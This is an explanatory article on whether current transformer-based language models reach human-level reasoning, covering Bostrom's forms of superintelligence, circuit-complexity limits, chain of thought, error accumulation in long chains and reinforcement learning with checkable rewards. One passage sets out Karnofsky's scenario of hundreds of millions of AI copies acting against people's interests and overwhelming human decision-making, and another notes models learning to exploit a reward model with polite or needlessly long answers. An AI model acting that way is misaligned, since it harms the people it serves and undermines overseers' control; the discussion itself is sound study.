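# Human-level reasoning in AI: whether current architectures reach it, and whether hard problems yield to more thinking or need better thinking

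## The two claims, and what speed, scale and quality mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science concerned with machines that do work that would otherwise require human thought. Its best-known products in 2026 are large language models, which are programs that read and write text. People use them to answer questions, write software and attempt research. Researchers disagree about how well these systems reason, meaning how well they draw new conclusions from the information they have. They also disagree about what would follow if a system reasoned as well as a person.

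That disagreement involves two claims. The speed-and-copies claim is that an AI that reasoned only as well as a person would still be powerful and dangerous, because it would run faster than a person and in many copies. The quality claim is that some problems can't be solved by any practical amount of human-level thinking, and that only better thinking will solve them. Neither claim settles whether systems built like today's can reach human-level reasoning at all. Someone could believe they can't and still accept both claims about some later design.

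### How current systems work

A language model works on tokens, units of text about as long as a short word. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this to build the answer. The model's behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers set during training. In training, the model predicts each next token in a vast body of text, and each prediction receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The training procedure adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower the average penalty.

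Nearly all of these models use a transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, giving more weight to the relevant ones, and further arithmetic reworks the result. The number of layers is fixed, so the model can do only a fixed number of these steps in sequence before it produces the next token.

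A model can also write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Because the model reads its own earlier tokens, it can build on a result from one line in the next, much as a person does on scrap paper. Longer chains require more computation, and developers can allow more of it for harder problems.

Training a model to predict human text does not in itself favour correct answers over common ones, so developers add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem many times, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more probable. This was once a minor last step. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues write in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that the later stages of training, often built around such tasks, have begun to use as much computing as text prediction,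 or more. After training, developers freeze the parameters, so a model in use keeps no lasting memory of its work unless someone stores notes for it.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a piece of code. A program carries out the command and returns the result as text for the model to read. The loop can go on for many steps, and many agents can run at the same time.

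Mathematics has an unusually strict way to check such work. Lean is a programming language in which a person or a model can write a proof so that a computer can verify every step. If the proof passes, it establishes the statement as written in Lean, but people still have to judge whether that statement matches what mathematicians meant by the original problem.

### Human-level at what, and compared with whom

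A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than any person, but nobody thinks it reasons as well as one. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calls this kind of system a "savant", meaning one that far exceeds people in one or a few domains but not in the rest. So calling a system "human-level" means little without naming the task.

It also needs a group of people to compare the system with. Suppose a system scores 60 per cent on a final-year university mathematics examination, on which the average adult would score close to zero, a typical student 60 and a professor 95. The system is far above human level compared with the average adult, exactly at it compared with the typical student, and well below it compared with the professor.

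Such standards can differ enormously. Genewein and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They reserve "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for one that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. A system as good as a leading expert in every field would fall between the two. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI has "reached human level" arises because people have different points on this range in mind.

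The question of whether current designs reach human-level reasoning is ambiguous in the same way. A transformer might match the average adult on every written reasoning test and still fall short of mathematicians at research mathematics. Genewein and colleagues think that scaling up text prediction alone will not produce even AGI. They leave open whether the additions developers are already making will be enough, or whether some flaw will require a different design.

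### Three ways to be more than human

The usual terms for intelligence beyond human level come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In chapter 3 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) reproduces his definitions.

A *speed superintelligence* "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". If a competent lawyer needs a hundred working days to go through the documents in a case, an equally competent system that works a hundred times faster needs one day. It finds and misses the same things the lawyer would have.

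A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. No present company or university meets this standard, but the principle is familiar. A hundred translators can finish a thousand-page manual in roughly the time one of them takes to translate ten pages, plus the time they spend agreeing on terms.

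A *quality superintelligence* is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom compares this to the gap between people and other animals. A chimpanzee would not prove that there are infinitely many primes even in a thousand years, while an attentive fifteen-year-old can follow the proof in ten minutes. He also points out that some people lack one particular ability, such as recognising a simple tune, but otherwise think normally.

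In the two claims, *speed* is the number of sequential steps of thought one system takes in an hour of clock time. *Scale* is the number of copies running at once. *Reasoning quality* is how good each step is when the amount of thinking is fixed. It covers which ideas the reasoner considers, how well it picks among them, and how rarely it errs. Speed and scale both add to *research time*, the total thinking spent on a problem. In a year, one system running at a hundred times human speed does a hundred researcher-years of thinking, and so does a group of a hundred systems running at human speed.

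Speed and scale are not interchangeable, even when the total amount of thinking is the same. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. Copies help when the work divides into parts, but they have to communicate with each other, which a single fast system does not. The summary concludes that a speed superintelligence can do at least as well as a comparable collective. A group of people has a variety of knowledge and approaches that a single fast thinker may lack, although the summary notes that a fast system could try varied approaches one after another.

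Speed in this sense also differs from hardware speed. Bostrom's 2009 essay *Superintelligence*, which shares its title with his later book, says that an artificial neuron can run a million times faster than a biological one. Trazzi and Yampolskiy caution that clock speed alone does not determine a processor's performance, and that the brain does far more of its work in parallel than modern processors do. Components that run a million times faster may therefore produce much less than a million-fold increase in steps of thought per hour.

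In the same essay, Bostrom suggests that machines' "qualitative" advantages, from better architectures and learning algorithms, are harder to predict than gains in processing power and may matter more. Predictions of runaway progress also need to separate speed from quality. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, since minds could run ever faster without any of them becoming a better thinker.

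### The two claims in full

The speed-and-copies claim rests on the fact that training a large model takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trains the first system with human-level skills already owns the machines to run a great many copies. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, supposed that around 2036 a developer builds a system able to do anything a remote worker could do. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculated that the computing used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The figure depends on modelling assumptions and could be very different, but the argument would hold even if it were much lower.

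Copies also have advantages over new human recruits. Each starts with everything the original learned, and its operators can pause it, restore it from a backup or duplicate it at short notice. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of AGI systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's systems, would amount to superintelligence even if each stayed at human level.

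So far, this is a claim about power. The claim about danger also requires that such a population might act against people's interests, which Karnofsky deliberately assumes in his essay to ask what would happen next. He concludes that the AIs would not need superior reasoning to be dangerous, because their numbers and resources could be enough. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, he described the prospect as an AI "population explosion" that could outpace human decision-making.

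The weakest step in the argument is from many copies to proportionate power. People in groups gain from specialising and from seeing things differently, but copies of one model may share the same blind spots. Genewein and colleagues list as an open research question how much better a group of near-identical models can do than its members working separately.

The best starting point for the quality claim is the arithmetic of search. Suppose a proof takes 20 correct choices in a row, with ten options at each choice and no sign of success until the end. That gives 10²⁰ possible routes. If a human tries one route per second, a million copies of a reasoner working at a thousand times human speed would try a billion routes a second and need about 3,000 years to try them all. A single reasoner at human speed, with judgement good enough to narrow each choice to two plausible options, would face only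 2²⁰ routes, about a million, and could try them all in twelve days.

Real problems are easier than this, because a solver can often spot a wrong turn early and build on partial results. But they do share the same structure. Genewein and colleagues observe that brute-force search fails in nearly every domain beyond toy examples, including chess, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently. The word "practical" in the claim matters for the same reason. It answers the objection that quality is just speed, since a patient person with enough paper could carry out any computation by hand.

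Defenders and critics of the quality claim disagree about what extra thinking produces. If a thousand more researcher-years mostly go into the same unpromising routes, the claim holds. But people also use their thinking to invent notation, tools and theories that improve their later choices, and in that way more thinking gradually produces better thinking. Bostrom argued similarly that his three forms differ in what they can do directly, but that each could eventually build the others, so their reach is the same in the long run. A population of fast, ordinary minds might solve a hard problem by first designing a better mind. The quality claim would then be about the order of events and how long they take.

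The quality claim is easy to confuse with what Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that AI systems trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but cannot form new ones from raw data. They think it highly improbable that a modern model would arrive at general relativity if it were trained on as much text as today's models, but limited to the science of the time before Newton. People did get from that science to general relativity, so the barrier, if it exists, is a way in which machines fall short of people, and it bears first on whether current designs reach human level. The quality claim is about problems for which human-level thinking is not good enough.

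Both claims can be true. A hundred million fast, competent agents could overwhelm institutions that depend on human reaction times and still make no progress on a problem that needs an idea none of them would have. Accepting one claim is therefore no reason to reject the other. For instance, an AI that cannot produce deep new ideas is not necessarily safe.

### What can hold up a research problem

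Which claim matters for a given problem depends on what limits progress on it. The limit may be the quality of reasoning, where investigators have tried the ideas they can think of and would spend more hours on variations of them. It may instead be the amount of thinking. A proof that splits into ten thousand routine cases needs no new idea, only more work than anyone has given it, so speed and copies help immediately.

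Solving some problems requires waiting for experimental data. To learn whether a drug delays disease over ten years, someone has to give it to patients and wait, unless an early sign reliably predicts the result. Genewein and colleagues point out that nobody can simulate living organisms, economies or the weather precisely enough to replace observation, and that faster thinking doesn't speed up chemical reactions. Suppose a project takes two years of thought and then three years of trials. Thinking a hundred times faster cuts the two years to about a week, but the trials still take three years.

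The remaining limit is the computing power that the problem itself requires, beyond what it takes to run the thinkers. A researcher with a promising idea for training large models may need an expensive training run to find out whether it works. Artificial researchers would also have to wait for the results, and running them would take up machines that their experiments need.

Easing one of these limits can partly make up for another. A better hypothesis reduces the need for experiments, a clever algorithm reduces the need for computing, and a large simulation can sometimes replace a trial. It is therefore hard to tell what is holding up an unsolved problem. It may have gone unsolved for decades because an idea is missing, or because too few people have worked on it for long enough.

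## What a transformer can compute, with and without written-out reasoning

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a fixed number of sequential steps before producing each token. An 80-layer network runs the same 80 layers on a ten-word question as on a hundred-page document. A longer input increases the work within each layer, which processes all the tokens at once, but not the number of sequential steps.

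Theorists study this kind of computation with circuits, networks of simple gates that turn a string of ones and zeros into an answer. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is how many operations have to happen in sequence. A threshold gate counts the ones among its inputs and compares the count with a set number, for example to check whether at least three of six inputs are ones. TC0 is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve with constant depth and polynomial size. As the input length n grows, the depth stays the same and the size grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reviews the work that compares transformers with circuits. The comparison suits transformers because their attention layers behave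 like a fixed series of parallel stages.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that every problem a transformer can solve in a single pass lies in TC0. The proof assumes that each number in the network has only about log n bits for an input of n tokens. With unlimited digits, a network could pack its whole input into one number, and earlier proofs that allowed this gave transformers the power of a general-purpose computer. For an input of 2,048 tokens, the limit of the 2020 model GPT-3, log n is 11 bits, which is enough to record a position in the text but far too few to hold the text itself. Real networks use 16 or 32 bits however long the input gets, which is a stricter limit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, showed that a fixed number of bits confines a single pass to AC0, a smaller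 class whose circuits can't use majority gates.

TC0 includes nontrivial problems, such as sorting and the multiplication and division of whole numbers, as *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes. The problems that probably fall outside it are ones where each step needs the result of the step before, such as solving a system of linear equations. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that transformers have this limit because they do so much of their work in parallel, which is also what makes them practical to train at huge scale. Any equally parallel design would probably have similar limits.

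### A long list of shuffles

Five cups, labelled A to E, stand in a row. The task is to work out their final order after a long list of shuffles, such as "swap the first two cups" or "move the last cup to the front". The result depends on the sequence of the shuffles. Swapping the first two cups and then moving the last one to the front gives E B A C D, while doing it the other way round gives A E B C D.

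Five cups have only 120 possible orders, so the task needs very little memory. One person applying the shuffles in order needs as many steps as there are shuffles, but a team can do it faster. Any two neighbouring shuffles combine into one with the same effect, so a big enough team can combine all the neighbouring pairs at once, halving the list, and repeat until one is left. That takes ten rounds for 1,024 shuffles and 20 for about a million. The number of rounds grows slowly but without limit as the list gets longer, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

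A single pass might still succeed by some cleverer method that needs no extra rounds. The class NC1 contains the problems that circuits of ordinary two-input gates can solve with polynomial size and a depth that grows like log n, as the number of rounds does here. In 1986 David Barrington proved that every problem in NC1 can be translated into composing a list of shuffles of five objects, so composing such shuffles is as hard as anything in the class. If a constant-depth threshold circuit could handle the cups, it could handle all of NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Complexity theorists widely believe that they differ, but nobody has proved it. The claim that a single pass can't compose the shuffles therefore depends on the conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1, as *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) makes explicit. Constant-depth threshold circuits can handle four cups, because shuffles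 of four objects break down into stages within which the order doesn't matter.

Even if the conjecture is true, it rules out less than it appears to for lists of ordinary length. If a network needs two layers for each round of combining, forty layers are enough for a million shuffles, so the theorem doesn't explain why a real model loses track of 30. Merrill and Sabharwal give the same warning about all their negative results, which apply to "large enough" inputs. A network might still solve short ones easily.

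### What written steps add

A model that writes out its reasoning can work through the list one shuffle at a time. For example, the list might have four shuffles: swap the first two cups, move the last cup to the front, reverse the row, and swap the second and fourth cups. Starting from A B C D E, the model writes B A C D E, then E B A C D, then D C A B E, then D B A C E, which is the answer. For each line, it has to find the order it just wrote, find the next shuffle and apply it. Each line takes the same small amount of work whether the list has four shuffles or four thousand, so a fixed number of layers can do it. According to *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, one or two layers are enough.

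The same idea works for any circuit, because a model can write down the value of one gate at a time. Li and colleagues proved that with T written steps a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. They also trained small transformers on several artificial problems. A parallel method can add numbers in a cycle, as on a clock face, and a single layer solved the simplest version without written steps. For composing shuffles, repeatedly squaring a number and evaluating circuits, the networks that answered immediately needed a great many layers or failed completely. Those that wrote out intermediate steps succeeded once they had more than a few layers.

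How much written-out reasoning helps depends on its length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, analyzed what a transformer gains as the number of steps grows with the input length n. About log n steps, or ten for an input of a thousand tokens, add little. With a number of steps proportional to n, a transformer can imitate any machine that has a fixed number of internal states, which is enough for the cups example. About n² steps are enough to decide whether one point in a network of one-way streets can be reached from another. With any polynomial number of steps allowed, transformers can decide exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

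"Exactly" means the proof has two halves. In the first, Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that carries out one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, for each token it writes. The transformer stores its memory in the written tokens and uses attention to retrieve it. This half requires an idealised form of attention and slight changes to the usual design. The second half, which needs no such changes, shows that an ordinary computer can simulate, in roughly t² + n² time, a transformer that writes t tokens. A transformer that writes a polynomial number of tokens can therefore solve only problems in P.

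The theorem describes what some transformer could compute with as long a context as it needed. P allows any polynomial number of steps, and Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large transformer for that many is probably impractical. An n³ method on a thousand-token input could require a billion tokens, whereas Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of how much text a real model can take in.

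If the conjecture holds, no polynomial number of copies of a model can make up for the missing sequential steps without exchanging intermediate results. If a million copies each answer the cup problem in a single pass and then vote, the vote adds one threshold gate to the end of a set of constant-depth circuits, so the whole arrangement is still in TC0. Copies that pass each other intermediate results can do better, because they can combine neighbouring pairs in rounds as the team does.

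### What a network can learn to do on longer inputs

The theorems so far show that suitable parameters exist, but training has to find them from examples of limited length. A method that works on every training example may fail on longer ones.

In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (April 2026), Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues asked which problems a transformer can learn from short worked examples and then solve reliably at much greater lengths. Under an idealised model of training, with a fixed set of tokens and the standard ways of marking position, they found that the answer is again TC0. Written steps still let some transformer solve a problem outside TC0, but a transformer trained on short examples isn't guaranteed to keep solving it as the inputs grow.

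A model working through a long record has trouble locating the particular places it must copy from and finding the most recent of several entries about the same thing. For copying, Kraus and colleagues give each position its own label, called a signpost token, which the model can use to look it up. For the most recent entry, they have the model write down changes instead of values. Suppose a memory cell starts at 0 and the record shows four changes from 0 to 1 and three changes back. The model can tell by counting that the cell now holds 1, without finding the latest entry. They prove that a transformer can learn to imitate any Turing machine in a way that carries over to longer inputs if the supply of signposts grows with the problem. Any real model has a limited supply of tokens, but its context window is also limited, so half as many signposts as the window has positions would be enough.

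The tests used transformers with 25 million parameters, trained on sequences of up to 30 or 50 items and tested on sequences up to twice as long. On parity, which asks whether a string contains an even number of ones, recording changes worked reliably at double the training length, while an ordinary chain of thought failed. On shuffles of five objects, signposts alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and the two methods together did better. These figures come from the three best of seven training runs, so a typical run may do worse. The formats also helped three existing language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, given five worked examples in the prompt and no extra training.

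Doubling the length falls far short of the unlimited lengths in the theorem, and the remedy requires someone to know which quantities change. This is obvious for cups and memory cells but, as Kraus and colleagues admit, much less obvious for real-world problems.

Valle and Reid (2026), in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, found the same gap in networks of about a million parameters that had to find the most deeply nested part of a string of brackets. Networks trained only on strings of 32 bracket pairs nested 16 deep got 99.8 per cent of new strings of that kind right, and essentially none at other depths. Training on a variety of depths helped a great deal, and so did written steps in most tests. With written steps, accuracy was above 95 per cent at depths between those in training. At greater depths it was 67 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for networks that answered directly.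 Accuracy collapsed when the researchers replaced the steps' contents with dots, so the benefit came from what the networks wrote rather than from the extra tokens.

### Errors in long chains

A model that has learned a correct method still has to carry it out without error. In their February 2026 survey, *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues name exactness as one of three barriers, alongside depth and the limited amount of information that tokens can exchange in each layer. Neural networks are best at smooth functions, where a small change in the input makes a small change in the output. Arithmetic isn't smooth, since adding 1 to 9,998 changes one digit while adding 1 to 9,999 changes them all. Yuan and colleagues argue that small errors at such jumps compound from step to step, and they recommend combining neural networks with symbolic programs, adding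 external memory or letting the number of layers grow with the problem.

The argument is stronger for a single pass than for written reasoning. A written token is a discrete symbol, so a small numerical error inside the network usually disappears when the model picks the right token anyway. The error carries over to the next step only if the model picks a wrong token. The survey also overstates its case in places. It says that transformers of fixed depth can't do multi-digit addition, which is hard to reconcile with a complexity class that includes multiplication. It attributes GPT 5.2 Pro's score of 29.2 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, to "intrinsic difficulty", but low scores at one date are poor evidence of a permanent barrier.

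In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a conference paper from June 2026, Guo, Wu and Yiu measured how errors build up. In their main puzzle, the solver has to put 8, 12 or 16 objects into a target order by swapping neighbours. They set the difficulty by the minimum number of swaps needed, from 1 to 60, and tested twelve models that wrote out their reasoning. Accuracy fell below 50 per cent at between 19 and 31 swaps, depending on the model. GPT-4o solved 78 per cent of puzzles that needed 10 swaps, 34 per cent at 30 and fewer than 10 per cent beyond 50.

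They explain the decline with an error rate that rises as the chain gets longer. If the chance of a mistake at step d is ε₀ + γd/L, then the chance of m steps without a mistake is at most

exp(−mε₀ − γm(m + 1)/2L).

For GPT-4o, Guo and colleagues use ε₀ = 0.02 and γ/L = 0.001, so the error rate starts at about 2 per cent and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step. The bound falls to one half at 22 steps, whereas with a constant error rate of 2 per cent it would take about 35. Someone who wanted 95 per cent reliability could trust only about the first two steps. The formula matches the measured scores well, but they fitted it to those scores, so the match isn't independent evidence for their explanation.

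They then let the models call a solver, an exact program for this type of puzzle. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models got 76 to 94 per cent right when they could call it and 17 to 42 per cent right by written reasoning alone. The models only had to pass the solver the problem and copy back the answer, so Guo and colleagues accept that the gap is an upper limit on what tools add. In ordinary use, an agent would have to recognise that a program could do the job, and write it.

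The paper's larger claim is that the limit lies in the architecture. Telling a model how many swaps it needed raised accuracy by only about 6 percentage points on average, encouraging it to reason for longer raised it by about 1, and fine-tuning on 5,000 ideal solutions raised it by 0.9. But the fine-tuning covered only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and the reasoning models ran at medium effort. The smaller o3-mini also reached 31 swaps while o3 reached 29, which suggests that training and reasoning strategy matter as well as network size. The results show that unaided chains were fragile in models up to Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, but they don't establish a limit for transformers in general.

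A second set of tests suggests that language models are very inefficient at formal reasoning, not incapable of it, as Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*. They had twelve models from 2024 and 2025 follow the rules of simple abstract machines on 115 tasks. The best model, o3, got every part right on 27.8 per cent of the tasks, and accuracy fell sharply as the inputs got longer. Ordinary programs solved the same tasks in under a thousandth of a second. However, when DeepSeek V3.1 had 32 attempts at each task and needed only one to be correct, its score rose from 12.5 to 39.1 per cent and showed no sign of levelling off. An error rate per step would produce both sets of results. The theorems don't establish how low training can push that rate, so it has to be measured.

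### The Illusion of Thinking

This dispute became widely known through an earlier paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. It tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of discs on one of three pegs. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767. A short, well-known rule generates all the moves, so a bigger tower requires more steps without a mistake but no new idea.

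The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero past a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning. Many readers took this as proof that the models only appeared to reason. Critics replied that the larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles needed more text than the models could produce, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so every answer counted as a failure.

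The river-crossing objection is decisive for the puzzles it covers, but the objection about length works only for the tallest towers. At ten tokens a move, fifteen discs take more than 300,000 tokens, and Dong and colleagues list output limits of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens for leading models of 2025. Ten discs take only about 10,000 tokens, well within those limits. Accumulated error is enough to explain failures at that size. A model that makes one mistake in every hundred moves would complete all 1,023 moves about once in 30,000 attempts, while one that makes a mistake every thousand moves would succeed about one time in three. A steep collapse can therefore come from a modest error rate, even if the model grasps the rule. Valle and Reid, who cite three of the replies, say it is still contested whether such failures come from the architecture or from practical limits.

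Guo and colleagues' swapping puzzle is a similar test on somewhat newer models. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 34.8 per cent by written reasoning and 93.6 per cent with the solver. An agent doesn't have to write out the Tower of Hanoi moves either, since a program of a few lines can print them all.

### People without pen and paper

A person who had to name the final order of the cups at a glance would be in much the same position as a transformer in a single pass. Given time, though, a person can keep the current order in mind and update it with each shuffle, without writing anything. Brain activity feeds back on itself, so the number of steps isn't fixed in advance. A transformer has no such loop within a single pass, but its written tokens supply one. Merrill and Sabharwal call them "a kind of recurrent state". A model with a chain of thought is therefore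 fairly compared with a person who is thinking, and a model that answers immediately with a person's first impression.

People also have limits when they work in their heads. Their memory is finite, so they can't multiply arbitrarily long numbers, and they make mistakes. Few people could go through the 1,023 moves of a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi in their heads without losing their place, but we don't conclude from this that people can't reason. They write things down, check their work or use a computer. If a test of human-level reasoning allows people these aids, it should also allow the model a chain of thought and tools.

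The theorems therefore leave open whether transformers can match human reasoning. The limit on a single pass disappears with enough written steps, and developers no longer rely on single-pass answers for hard problems. If the thinking behind a mathematical discovery is a computation of some kind, then some transformer could in principle carry it out one written token at a time. But a second of brain activity might correspond to an enormous number of Turing machine steps, and the theorem guarantees only one such step per token. To reason as well as a mathematician in a practical number of tokens, a model would need shortcuts that no theorem guarantees, and it would have to learn them in training.

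## What training on checkable problems adds

Developers teach a model such shortcuts mainly through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The training usually starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR makes that model a better reasoner or only helps it more quickly find reasoning it could already produce.

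### One round of training

In each round of training, the model writes several attempts at each problem in a batch. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical set-up, with 128 problems per batch and eight attempts per problem, each up to 8,192 tokens long. The attempts differ because a program picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. A checker then gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

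A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each attempt against the others at the same problem:

score = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r).

If two of the eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The procedure then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to the scores. The next round uses the adjusted model. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the adjustment.

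The checker tests only the final answer, so the score applies to the whole attempt. If an attempt reaches the right answer despite a false step, training makes that step more likely too.

In principle, this loop can take a model beyond the human text it began from. Text prediction penalises every departure from what people wrote, including their mistakes, while reinforcement makes any method that works more probable, even one that the model finds by chance and nobody has written down. AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at the board game Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Language may be harder, because there are vastly more possible texts than moves on a board, and Yue and colleagues suspect that current methods explore them poorly.

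The loop needs a checker because it reinforces anything that earns the reward. The checker can be a program that compares a number with the known answer, runs code on test cases or verifies a proof in Lean. Developers can instead use a second model that imitates human ratings, but the first model may then learn to exploit the second's weaknesses. *Scaling Up RL*, an NVIDIA report (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of answers that are superficially polite or needlessly long. A checking program can judge work that its designers couldn't have produced, because checking is often much easier than solving. For example, most people would need a while to find the two prime factors of 8,051, but they could quickly check 83 and 97 by multiplying them.

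Good checkers are rarer outside mathematics and programming. For science questions, the NVIDIA team started with 274,000 problems. They removed those without a usable answer, then kept only the 25,000 for which an existing model, DeepSeek-R1, had given the same answer as the source. This filter removed many faulty problems, but also any that DeepSeek-R1 couldn't solve, which would be the most useful for training a better reasoner.

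### Counting attempts with pass@k

To find out whether training has added anything new, researchers compare models over many attempts. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

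With p = 0.01, one attempt succeeds 1 per cent of the time, but a hundred attempts include at least one success about 63 per cent of the time. If p = 0, the chance of success stays at zero for any number of attempts.

For a language model, p is never exactly zero, because the model gives every token some probability. Yue and colleagues point out that even random tokens would form a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. The practical question is therefore whether p is large enough to be useful, and a test can easily miss a small p. A model with p = 0.001 has about a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row.

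Researchers average pass@k over a set of problems, and the model with the higher average at k = 1 can have the lower average when k is large. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 20 per cent of attempts and another on 2 per cent. After training, it solves the first on 90 per cent of attempts and the second almost never. Average pass@1 rises from 11 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems and the trained model only one.

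### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue and colleagues found this reversal in tests of mathematics, programming and problems with images. For mathematics they used models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters and k up to 1,024. The trained models were better at small k, in one comparison by nearly 30 per cent. As k reached the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and overtook them. On a set of university-level problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128.

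Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), one of the test sets, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that the models rarely solved. On school arithmetic, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On the 2024 AIME, it had one for five of six, leaving out an ambiguous case. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, since a guessed program would have to pass every test case.

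Yue and colleagues conclude that the training they studied mostly raises the probability of solutions the base model could already produce, and loses some rare ones. Their direct evidence that the trained model's solutions were not new is more limited, because it comes from only two problems. On those problems, the base model assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability as its own more typical ones.

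Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions from a stronger model, did extend the range. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters did better than its base model at every k. The same network could therefore reason better than it did after text prediction or reinforcement learning, so the base model's limit didn't come from the architecture.

If training only makes existing reasoning quicker to find, more attempts could achieve the same result, as long as a checker can pick out the successful one. A base model with a 1% chance of success per attempt needs 69 attempts to match a trained model that succeeds half the time on its first. If training improves the quality of reasoning, the trained model can solve problems that the base model wouldn't solve in any practical number of attempts.

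The two readings differ less than they seem to, because reasoning well partly means picking well among the ideas one already has, and a higher pass@1 from attempts of the same length means the model picks better. Such improvements compound over many steps. In the earlier example of a proof with 10²⁰ possible routes, a model that had learned from shorter problems to make each of the 20 choices correctly nine times in ten would succeed about one time in eight. Learning to choose better on short problems could therefore make a long one solvable for the first time. Yue and colleagues' curves show no such gain overall, but the base model could already solve most of their problems with enough attempts.

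### Claims that training adds new abilities

NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning, 2025) is the best-known work on the other side. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later versions cover ProRL, this penalty comes to dominate after a few hundred steps and progress stalls. ProRL periodically replaces the reference copy with a recent version of the model so that training can continue. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that ProRL's longer training extended what the model could solve on tasks where the base model did badly, specifically two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. The paper's own experiments used artificial problems designed to require unfamiliar strategies, and training in stages led a model to solve an entire family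 of them.

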